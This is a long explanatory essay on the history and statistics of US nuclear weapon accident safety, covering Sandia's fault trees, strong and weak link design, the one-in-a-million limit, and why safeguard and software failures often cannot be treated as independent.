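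High currents were a danger as well as heat from outside. In another test, engineers sent very high currents through the ground circuit of a board from the W72, a warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. The current charred the plastic and splattered metal across the board, and both created connections the designers had never intended. The W72 had only just finished development, and the factory had made about five. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall them. Engineers then added fuses to the recalled weapons and the rest of the production run to prevent such currents.

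These results undid the kind of calculation shown earlier for the invented bomb. Its fault tree listed two ways past the safety switch, because a circuit diagram would show only those two. Suppose that in a fire there is also an even chance of a charred path around the switch. The estimate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.5 + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

That is 2,500 times the original answer and 500 times the accident limit. We can no longer safely assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of stray power, because charring may also connect a power source to the switch. More tests of the switch would not have revealed the mistake, because the switch itself has not failed.

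Sandia's engineers collected damaged hardware to show visitors. Weaver describes a "burned board room" where they could demonstrate that boards melted and shorted in unexpected places, that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and that an impact could force switches closed. They also took a display of burned and crushed parts to briefings after 1974, when Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler called for seven air-delivered weapon systems to be retired or modified. The National Security Archive reports that some defence officials reacted with anger because they saw the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. One of them was Donald Cotter, who had earlier led the Sandia staff that sponsored the fault-tree program.

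### An agreement not to give numbers

Not all engineers at Sandia's two sites, in Albuquerque and Livermore, California, shared this distrust of probabilities. Tom Brumleve at Livermore wanted to estimate safety statistically, using results collected from routine tests of stockpile components. Such tests can give good estimates of how often components fail in ordinary conditions, but the charring experiments had shown that those estimates might mean little in a fire.

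Another Livermore group, working on the warhead for a new version of Minuteman, seemed eager to apply numerical analysis to the warhead as well as the missile. In response, Stevens negotiated an agreement around 1970 with a Livermore colleague, Don Gregson, that the two sites would not attach probability estimates to nuclear safety analyses. The laboratory responsible for meeting the numerical limits in Walske's letter had therefore agreed, within about two years of the letter, not to calculate whether its weapons met them.

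Stevens did not object to fault trees themselves. His department encouraged engineers to use them to set out the logic of a safety argument, and even to allot probabilities among its parts to see whether the argument could plausibly succeed. Sandia still uses them in a similar way. Donnell explains that they help designers find the features that safety depends on most directly, so that the factory can control changes to those features more strictly. An engineer can use a fault tree to find that one broken part would defeat a safeguard, even without knowing how often that part breaks.

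In late 1969 Stevens also proposed probabilistic models of every operation that the Atomic Energy Commission carried out with nuclear weapons, to compare the risks and decide where to spend money on reducing them. Such a comparison is easier to defend than a claim about one burning warhead, because vehicles and aircraft crash often enough to have accident rates, and even a large error doesn't change the ranking of two operations if it affects both equally. The proposal got lost in the Commission's bureaucracy and did not resurface for three to five years.

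### The dispute of 1989 to 1994

Meanwhile, the nuclear power industry had adopted the numerical approach. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment of American nuclear power plants in the mid-1970s, used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that contribute to them. Sandia's fault-tree software, developed from the program that had difficulty with the stove, proved useful in that study.

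The method came back into use for weapons through a dispute over the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Sandia had by then been concerned about the warhead's safety for about fifteen years. The Department of Energy's member of a joint safety group had judged, in a minority opinion that contained no probabilities, that the weapon did not meet the required standards. In 1989 a new interdepartmental committee commissioned another study. Robert Barker, the committee's co-chairman from the Defense Department, required the study to use probabilistic risk assessment and produce numerical estimates. The Department of Energy had long maintained that the behaviour of weapon hardware in an accident was too unpredictable to quantify.

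Risk-assessment specialists at Sandia did much of the work on the study. In June 1990, after press coverage and questions in Congress, the Secretary of Defense ordered the missiles off the alert bombers until the study was complete. The specialists' report in July supported the earlier judgment that the weapon's safety was inadequate. The Secretary made the order permanent in December.

In December 1989, Sandia's president, Al Narath, had also ordered a six-month review of whether probabilistic risk assessment suited nuclear weapons. Outside pressure increased in 1993, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal oversight body, extended its attention to the plants that assemble and dismantle weapons. Stevens notes that several of its members came from the reactor field and none had worked on developing or producing weapons.

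The conflict peaked in 1994 over a draft report called *Surety 2000*, written by a working group with members from the Department of Energy and the weapons laboratories. As Stevens understood it, the draft would have made "defensibility" under outside review the main purpose of a safety assessment. Probabilistic methods would have replaced Sandia's arguments from physical principles, and the laboratory would have relied less on the independent judgment of engineers immersed in the technology. Stevens, by then a retired consultant, called the draft a "blatant end-run" around the established process. He was also insulted that it described numerical risk assessment as fairly new to nuclear weapons, and he prepared a presentation documenting its use in the field from 1955 to 1985.

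Stevens is partisan, and he acknowledges that others saw the matter differently. There is a good argument for defensibility, because an outside reviewer can inspect a fault tree line by line, question a number and see how much the answer changes. It is much harder to question the judgment of people whose main qualification is long experience with secret hardware. The W69 also shows how easily officials can ignore an expert who says only that a weapon is not safe enough.

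Supporters of the numerical approach went beyond the reactor industry's methods. *Risk assessment methodologies for nuclear weapons* (1994), a paper from Sandia's risk-assessment department, explains that reactor analysts worry mainly about keeping coolant around the core, while weapon analysts worry about electricity reaching the nuclear components during a crash or fire. The department had therefore developed fault trees that account for timing, fast calculations of heat and structural damage, and computer searches through large numbers of simulated accidents. These methods address part of the problem with the charred boards, because an analyst can estimate when a part will get hot enough to fail instead of assigning it a fixed failure rate.

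John Garrick, a specialist in reactor risk, later made a more general case in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Perspective of QMU*. He argued that the reactor and weapons fields both have to quantify the performance of complex systems with very little experience or test data on the events that matter most, so decades of practice with reactors might help the weapons laboratories. This is a reason to borrow techniques for handling uncertainty, but they cannot supply the missing data.

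Better simulation has not removed the difficulty either. Weaver (2014) describes computer models of weapons in accidents as far more sophisticated than earlier ones, but still relies on physical tests for complex conditions that the models cannot represent accurately. In its published accounts, Sandia National Laboratories still favours designs that depend on as few assumptions as possible about the accident.

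The W69 study showed that a weapon exceeded the limit, which is easier than showing that a weapon meets it. If a calculation puts the risk well above the limit and its inputs are not too pessimistic, the conclusion holds even if analysts missed a failure path, because another path would only add to the risk. To show that a weapon meets a limit of one in a million, analysts must also be confident that the risks from all the paths they left out add up to less than that.

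## Arguing from physical design instead of measured failure rates

Sandia's engineers could not list every short circuit that might form in a burning weapon, so they set out to design weapons in which most short circuits would not matter. By 1972 they had a scheme, which they called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. The laboratories now argue mainly from this design when they claim that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million limit.

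A detonation depends on a few critical parts, such as the detonators and the capacitor that stores their firing current. The new design puts these parts behind a strong barrier. Outside it, boards may char and loose wires may carry power almost anywhere, and the weapon should still be safe. The argument for this has three premises:

- While the barrier is intact, it keeps out any energy that could fire the weapon.
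- The openings in the barrier, without which the weapon could never work, stay shut unless they receive a signal that accidents will not imitate.
- Any accident severe enough to breach the barrier will first have permanently disabled a critical part.

If these premises are true, then at every moment of an accident either the barrier is holding or the weapon can no longer work. Sandia calls the premises isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Donnell adds that designers should be able to make the case without defining the accident precisely. They therefore don't need the complete list of failure paths that Project HOTPOINT could not produce.

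The design also changed what analysts had to find out. Previously, they had to predict how everything in a weapon would behave in a fire, including solder and circuit boards that nobody had designed with fires in mind. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes this as expecting the accident to manufacture a safety device. Analysts now ask whether a few parts will behave as their designers predicted. For example, engineers can heat a capacitor and a switch to test whether the capacitor fails first.

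Donnell defines "predictable" as certain to happen, given what engineers know about properties they can test and control. Designers prefer to rely on basic properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength. A material melts at much the same temperature in a crash as in a laboratory, but a charred circuit board may short in a different place every time.

### The barrier and the signal

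Physics gives good support to the claim that a closed metal shell keeps out stray electricity. But some energy always leaks through, so designers also choose firing parts that need an unusual kind or level of energy, then calculate how much leakage they can tolerate.

The openings in the barrier are harder to defend. Each is guarded by a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link. Plummer and Greenwood describe two weaknesses in the first strong links, which Sandia developed in the early 1970s. The switches used ordinary electrical contacts, and a high enough voltage could jump the gap. The detonator cables also had to pass through the barrier around the nuclear explosive, so an accident that exposed them might bypass the strong links. Some later weapons replaced the contacts with a transformer that works only when a moving part completes it. Others held a small explosive pellet out of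 line between the detonator and the main charge.

A strong link lets energy through only after it receives its own coded pattern, often a sequence of 24 events of two kinds. There are 2²⁴ such sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a random one has about a 6 in 100 million chance of matching. But accidents don't produce random sequences. A steady voltage might repeat one kind of event, and an alternating current might switch regularly between the two. Analysts therefore choose irregular patterns and check them against signals that could occur naturally. Most strong links also lock after receiving a wrong pattern, which prevents repeated stray pulses from eventually matching the code.

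These odds assume that the code isn't already inside the weapon, where a single fault might send it. In the tutorial *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (2009), Sandia safety engineer Jeffrey Brewer proposes a simple check: listing the parts of the system that would need modifying if the code changed. Any part on that list may hold some of the code.

Typically, one strong link responds to a code from the crew and the other to a pattern that reflects the weapon's flight, such as its acceleration or spin. An accidental drop can closely resemble a deliberate one, so the crew's code matters more in that kind of accident.

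### Which part fails first

No barrier survives every fire, so the argument also depends on a weak link, a critical part that designers deliberately make vulnerable. It is often the capacitor, built with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. A jet-fuel fire should ruin the capacitor before the strong links or the barrier fail.

Melting points determine whether the weak links fail before the strong links only if both get equally hot. *Probability of loss of assured safety in temperature dependent systems* (Helton, Johnson and Oberkampf, 2006) calculates the chance that the strong links fail before the weak links have disabled the weapon. *Margins associated with loss of assured safety* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry) also calculates the margin, which is the time when the strong links fail minus the time when the weak links fail.

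To see how sensitive such a calculation can be, suppose that in a certain fire the weak link fails after 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The strong link fails after 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the two times vary independently and follow normal distributions, the margin averages 10 minutes and has a standard deviation of

√(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 minutes

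The strong link fails first only if the margin falls below zero, which is about 4.5 standard deviations under its average. The probability of that is about 4 in a million.

Suppose a jet of flame hits the strong link but not the capacitor, so that the strong link fails after 16 minutes on average. The average margin falls to 6 minutes, and the probability rises nearly a thousandfold, to about 1 in 270, even though the melting points were all correct.

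These numbers are invented, but some first-generation weapons did have this problem. Their capacitor was not close to the strong link, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could defeat the strong link first. Designers now try to put the two side by side. Heating tests and simulations can estimate the average times well, but a figure of one in a million depends on the far tail of the distribution, where there are hardly any observations.

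### Manufacture and ageing

A factory may still build a sound design wrongly, or the parts may deteriorate. Sandia relies on strict control of manufacture and later tests samples from the stockpile. Donnell claims only that destructive tests of these samples provide "some confirmation" that components perform as expected.

Darby (2011), in *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation*, points out that the limits apply to weapons one at a time and assume that failures in different weapons are independent, although ageing could weaken many weapons in the same way. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, was less worried about age. He concluded in *Report to Congress* (1991) that safety problems generally come from the original design and may go unnoticed until long after a weapon enters service. A design mistake is in every weapon from the start, so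 sampling old weapons is a poor way to find it, though it is a good way to find corrosion.

### What the one-in-a-million figure means

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell for the House Armed Services Committee, explains where the one-in-a-million figure comes from. Analyses and tests gave confidence that one strong link would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to isolate the warhead over a very broad range of accidents. Multiplying the chances for two independent strong links gives one in a million. Even if that multiplication is valid, the one-in-a-thousand figure is partly a judgment, since tests alone could support it only after 3,000 trials without a failure.

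So the figure is argued from a weapon's design rather than measured as a frequency. The Drell panel wrote that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively", for all contingencies, that a weapon had achieved one in a million or one in a billion. Sandia's teaching material uses similarly cautious wording. Under the heading "Quantitative Design Goals", Brewer explains that if two subsystems each reached one in a thousand independently, the overall level "could be asserted to be achieved". *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) likewise describes a technical basis for "asserting" that a weapon can meet its requirements. Weaver claims more than the evidence can support, writing that a properly implemented design can assure both limits whatever accident occurs.

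The figure works as a design goal even though nobody can measure it, because designers can use it to work out that they need two strong links rather than one. But it is a coarse guide. If each link reduces the probability by a factor of a thousand, any limit from just under one in a thousand down to one in a million requires two links, so this method would have produced the same weapon if Walske had written one in 100,000.

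The figure can also express a degree of belief, meaning how confident informed engineers are that the weapon won't detonate. Brewer's 2014 tutorial quotes a statistics textbook that calls it "necessarily subjective" to declare events independent without data to show it. Such a belief can still be well founded, and a melting-point test supports it better than a guess about solder does. But nobody has made enough predictions at this level to learn how often they are wrong.

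An official who sees only "one in a million" can't tell how uncertain that estimate is. Analysts can be more honest about the uncertainty by reporting two numbers. *Evidence Theory Representations for Loss of Assured Safety*, by Helton and Brooks, applies a method that gives a "belief", which counts only the evidence that definitely points to a failure, and a "plausibility", which also counts the evidence that is compatible with one. The true probability should lie between them, and the wider the gap, the less the analysts know.

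### The chance that the argument is wrong

Everything so far gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it isn't. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The first term is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right, and the second is the same product for the case where it is wrong. In the paper's example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

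For a nuclear weapon in an accident, suppose that the design argument promises one in a million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If a flawed weapon has a 1 in 100 chance of detonating, the total is

10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The weapon's accident risk is then eleven times the limit, and about ten-elevenths of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. A third strong link could bring the promised figure down to one in a billion, but it would reduce the total risk by only about 9 per cent unless it also protected against the flaw.

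The table gives the total risk as a multiple of the accident limit, for a design that promises exactly one in a million.

| Chance of a serious flaw | If a flawed weapon detonates 1 time in 1,000 | If a flawed weapon detonates 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 101 |

To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw in an argument, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. These rates don't transfer directly to weapon engineers, who have more time and more reviewers than a nurse on a ward, but they make an error rate of one in a million look very ambitious for a complicated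 argument.

Ord and colleagues also suggest examining an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For the weak link, the theory is the physics of melting, which is about as well established as anything in engineering. The model is the account of how heat reaches each part, and hot spots can make it wrong. The calculations are the computer code and its inputs. Most of the doubt is therefore about the model, and measuring a melting point again would do little to reduce it.

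If the stated risk is one in a million, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower, so the possibility that a mistake means the weapon is safer than claimed is a weak objection. A better one is that designers leave safety margins, so many mistakes do no harm. The calculation already allows for this, because the 1 in 100 is an average over harmless and dangerous flaws. It's also the number we know least about.

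The problem gets worse as the promised figure gets smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the calculated risk is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics or the reasoning is wrong.

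A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can help, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Critics with no stake in the design can also help. The Drell panel recommended a "Red Team" for every weapon, with no members from the weapon's development team and with direct access to senior officials. The service that would use the weapon chaired the main safety groups at the time, and most of their members reported to that service. The panel also wanted those who claimed a system was safe to bear the burden of proof in any dispute.

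### Three warheads in 1990

The Drell panel had recently seen safety estimates go wrong. Over the previous three years, much faster computers had made it possible to simulate the start of a nuclear explosion in three dimensions. Earlier calculations had used only two, and the panel found some of them misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation turned out to be greater than specialists had believed.

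The clearest known case is the W79, an artillery shell that entered service around 1980. According to Wikipedia's *W79 Artillery Fired Atomic Projectile*, a simulation in early 1988 suggested that it was not one-point safe under certain conditions, and nuclear tests in December 1988 and February 1989 confirmed this. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder wrote in 1990 that the W79 and two other shells, the W48 and the W82, had not entirely met the nuclear safety requirements but were now one-point safe.

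*Time* grouped the W79 with the W69 and the W88 as warheads that some experts feared might explode accidentally, but their problems were quite different. The W69 lacked the new electrical design, and Kidder's 1991 report gave it a D, the lowest grade. The Secretary of Defense had ordered the missiles that carried it off alert bombers in 1990.

The W88, a submarine-missile warhead, did have the electrical design, and Kidder graded it C. Up to eight of them sit around a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate, and they contain conventional rather than insensitive high explosive. The panel feared that fragments from an exploding motor could hit a warhead at several points and scatter plutonium, or perhaps cause a nuclear yield. Strong links don't prevent this, because the explosive would go off without its detonators. One-point safety doesn't cover it either, and Donnell notes that there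 is still no design requirement for accidental explosions that start at several points. The panel wanted more data to establish whether the W88 met modern standards, though Kidder thought the tests so far suggested that it did.

Only the W79 gives direct evidence of how often a safety argument for a modern weapon turns out to be flawed. It is one of 24 entries on Kidder's list that joined the stockpile after 1968, which would suggest a rate of about 4 per cent. One case is weak evidence for a rate, and several of the 24 are versions of the same bomb. The fault also concerned the explosive, not the electrical system. Even so, nuclear tests could check one-point safety directly, and no comparable test exists for the electrical argument's one-in-a-million figure. On this evidence, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw looks optimistic.

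### The slow refit

The argument from design applies only to weapons that have the design. The first such weapon, the B61-5 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977, five years after Sandia worked out the scheme. By 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the design, and the Drell panel stated that the remaining weapons did not meet the established safety criteria.

An earlier presidential task group had found that the government knew of ways to improve the stockpile in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984, a delay it called distressing. Weaver attributes the slow pace to cost, and reports that both the Defense Department and the laboratories were reluctant to refit old weapons. The services had also long suspected that any added safety switch could fail when they needed the weapon to work. The usual course was to wait until a new weapon replaced the old one.

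While the stockpile contained both old and new designs, the old weapons accounted for nearly all of the risk. Suppose a weapon with the new design has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of detonating in an accident and an old one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. With 48 per cent of weapons still old, the chance for a weapon picked at random is about 1 in 2,100. Making the new design perfect would lower that chance by about 0.1 per cent, while refitting half of the old weapons would nearly halve it.

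By 1995, according to Mello, retirements and safer handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns, and Drell no longer thought it worth redesigning the weapons' nuclear components for safety. The electrical refit was still incomplete in 1998, when Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons had no coded strong links and that their firing systems had no room for them.

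## Combining safeguards: when failure probabilities may be multiplied

Engineers split the one-in-a-million requirement between two strong links, at one in a thousand each, so that they can test each link separately. The two links need a total of 6,000 tests without a failure, compared with 3 million if the pair is tested as a single unit. Wolfgang adds that a subsystem with a one-in-a-million failure probability is much harder and more expensive to build.

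The same scheme extends to the lifetime limit. In Wolfgang's simplified warhead, a firing signal must pass an ordinary internal safety switch and then two strong links. Each of the three has a failure probability of one in a thousand. In everyday conditions all three count, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives one in a billion. In his accident examples, Wolfgang assumes that the internal switch has failed, so only the two strong links count and the product is one in a million.

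Weaver warns that engineers may multiply probabilities in this way only if the subsystems' failure modes are independent, and that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design gets more complex. The 6,000 tests don't establish independence, because testing each link separately measures how often it fails but not whether the two tend to fail together.

### The general rule

For any two events A and B,

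P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Let A be the failure of the first strong link in an accident and B the failure of the second. Then P(B | A) is the chance that the second link fails in accidents where the first has failed. If the first failure makes the second no more or less likely, the two failures are independent. P(B | A) then equals P(B), and the rule reduces to multiplying P(A) by P(B).

Suppose the first link fails in one out of every thousand accidents. If the second link also fails in one out of every thousand of those cases, both fail in one accident in a million. If it fails in one out of twenty of those cases, both fail in one accident in 20,000. If it fails in all of them, the second link adds no protection.

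Separate parts do not necessarily fail independently. Two switches made in different factories, with no shared wiring, can still fail together if the same fire melts both.

### What a small shared cause does

Engineers call the failure of several safeguards through one shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The simplest model has one extra number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of each subsystem's failures that come from a cause that disables all of them. The remaining failures are independent. If each of two subsystems has a failure probability *p*, then

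P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With *p* at one in a thousand and 5 per cent of failures shared, this is

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

The true risk is about fifty times what plain multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. The table shows the result for other values of β, with each subsystem still failing one time in a thousand.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two subsystems both fail | Three subsystems all fail |
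|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 per cent | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third subsystem reduces the probability that all of them fail by a factor of a thousand if there is no common cause, but barely reduces it if 5 per cent of failures are shared. In the second case, multiplying the three failure probabilities would give one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of 50,000.

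To keep the combined failure probability of two subsystems near one in a million, designers have to hold the shared fraction below about 0.1 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent the risk is still double the limit. Such a low fraction is very hard to demonstrate. By the zero-failure bound, engineers would need to examine about 3,000 failures of one subsystem and find that none had a shared cause. At one failure per thousand tests, producing that many failures would take about 3 million tests, the number they hoped to avoid by splitting the requirement.

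The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every subsystem, when a real one may disable only some. Analysts usually estimate β from operating records. Power stations have long records of failed pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for strong links in burning weapons.

### How strong links could fail together

Brewer's *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles* describes the aim as several layers of safety features, "each having independent failure causes". In a weapon, the causes can overlap in several ways.

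The most obvious is a fire. According to Wolfgang, a long enough fuel fire reduces both strong links from an assured failure probability of one in a thousand to some unknown, lower level of safety. Their failure probabilities can then no longer be reliably multiplied, and safety depends on the weak link. Placing a weak link beside a strong link makes deliberate use of dependence, because the same heat reaches both. Separating two strong links, by contrast, makes it less likely that one hot spot or one blow will defeat both.

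An impact can also act on several safeguards at once. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms. Safeguards that rely on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, since a shock that forces one kind of mechanism may not affect another. Using different mechanisms also helps prevent repeated maintenance errors. A technician who misunderstands a procedure can make the same mistake on two identical switches, but is less likely to make an equivalent mistake on two switches that work differently.

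A wrong assumption is harder to guard against. Separate teams can design the two links, but both teams may take the same wrong melting temperature from a handbook. They also work from the same stockpile-to-target sequence, so if it omits a kind of accident, neither team will have designed for it.

### The one-point-safety calculation

Multiplication can also mislead when independence isn't the problem. An example is the calculation that the 1968 one-point rule ended, which relied on an accidental explosion being unlikely to start at a weapon's weak point:

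P(explosion starts there) × P(yield | it starts there) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

This follows the general rule correctly, because the second factor is already conditional on the first event. The first factor is questionable, though. Stevens gives it only as "say" 1 in 1,000, but fragments and fire reach the outer surface of the explosive first, and an accident may be more likely to affect some parts of that surface than others. The total risk is also the sum of the risks from every point where an explosion could start. If ten points were as weak as that one, and each was just as likely to be the starting point, the total would be 1 in 100,000. If every point were as weak, it would be 1 in 1,000 wherever the explosion started.

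Stevens used this episode to illustrate his complaint about errors that build up from term to term. If the chance of hitting the weak point was really 1 in 100, the result was wrong by a factor of ten, however carefully the laboratories had calculated the yield. The 1968 rule removed the need to guess that chance by requiring weapons to meet the limit at their worst point. A requirement can do the same for any factor that nobody can measure.

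### Programs written to be independent

A spare part protects against wear, because two switches seldom wear out at the same moment, but not against a design mistake, which every copy has. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures come from design mistakes, and when one copy of a program fails, a second copy receiving identical inputs will always fail too.

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a very reliable system, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

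Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program.

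Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 126, and the expected number on which three or more failed would have been less than one. Three or more programs actually failed on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed.

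The dependence is even clearer in particular programs. One from Virginia failed on only 71 inputs. Two of the Irvine programs, which each failed on about 1 in 700 inputs or fewer overall, failed on all 71 of those.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

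The extra programs still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the average failure rate for groups of three programs as 4 in 100,000, about 18 times lower than for one program. Multiplying the individual rates would have predicted a rate more than 600 times lower.

### The dispute over the experiment

Much of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students. They argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that the problem was small and the testing inadequate, and said their own experiments had found very few identical faults.

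Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles group's programs were much less reliable than their own, where the group had published failure rates. More importantly, they found no sign that the group had tested for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. NASA and four universities then had 20 programs written by a method closer to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the study. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* analyzed the results and again rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

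The critics argued more convincingly that the problem was overstated than that it didn't exist. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later flight-control experiment with stricter management and more testing, in which 11 of 12 programs ended up with no known faults. A majority vote among such programs will usually be right, but this is mainly because they have fewer faults, and it gives no reason to multiply their remaining failure rates.

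Estimates of the benefit also vary. For the NASA programs, the rates that Knight and Leveson quote imply that a group of three was 30 times more reliable than a single program. Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only four times.

Bishop also found that the shared specification was a major source of common faults. In a German experiment on reactor-shutdown software, only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing were related to it. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of those in the specification. The stockpile-to-target sequence is a similar shared specification for strong links.

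### Why hard inputs make separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that separate teams are not enough. Imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion whose program would fail on input *x*. A high θ means a hard input. If E stands for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, then for programs chosen at random

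P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities gives E[θ]². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as multiplication predicts. The prediction is exact only if every input is equally hard.

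Suppose every programmer handles the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, and one programmer in ten gets the other 1 per cent wrong. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. Joint failure is more likely than that product, even though the programmers have not influenced each other, because once one program has failed, the input must be among the hard 1 per cent, and the second program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on it.

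In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing, and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would have less than a one in a billion chance of failing. With the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assume across inputs, it takes seventeen programs. If some inputs make more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. Language models have made extra versions easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. However, these models may also share errors.

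Researchers have since extended this reasoning beyond software, and it applies to strong links if accidents take the place of inputs. Suppose 1 accident in 100 is so severe that each link has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and all other accidents are harmless. Each link then fails in one accident in a thousand on average, but both fail in one in ten thousand, whereas multiplying the averages gives one in a million. Engineers can therefore multiply the two figures of one in a thousand only if they hold in every credible accident. A test programme that mixes mild accidents with severe ones can't show this, because it measures only the average.

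Bishop identified another reason why unrelated faults can show up together. Suppose a program gives "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. If it wrongly computes one condition as false, the answer is still "yes" as long as another condition is true. The mistake changes the answer only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on the same inputs for every version of the program.

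If the other conditions are all false with probability *q*, and two versions make internal errors independently at rates *a* and *b*, their visible failure rates are *aq* and *bq*. Multiplying these rates gives *abq*², but the probability that both versions fail visibly is *abq*. This is 1/*q* times as high, or 100 times if *q* is 1 in 100. Bishop suggests that the anti-missile problem may have been something of a worst case because it contained many such conditions.

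### When deliberate differences do better

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs, θ_A and θ_B, and

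P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if programs written by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If method A's programs fail only on one set of inputs and method B's only on a separate set, the two programs never fail together, and the pair is safer than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. A weak link that fails in the fires that threaten a strong link gives the same kind of benefit.

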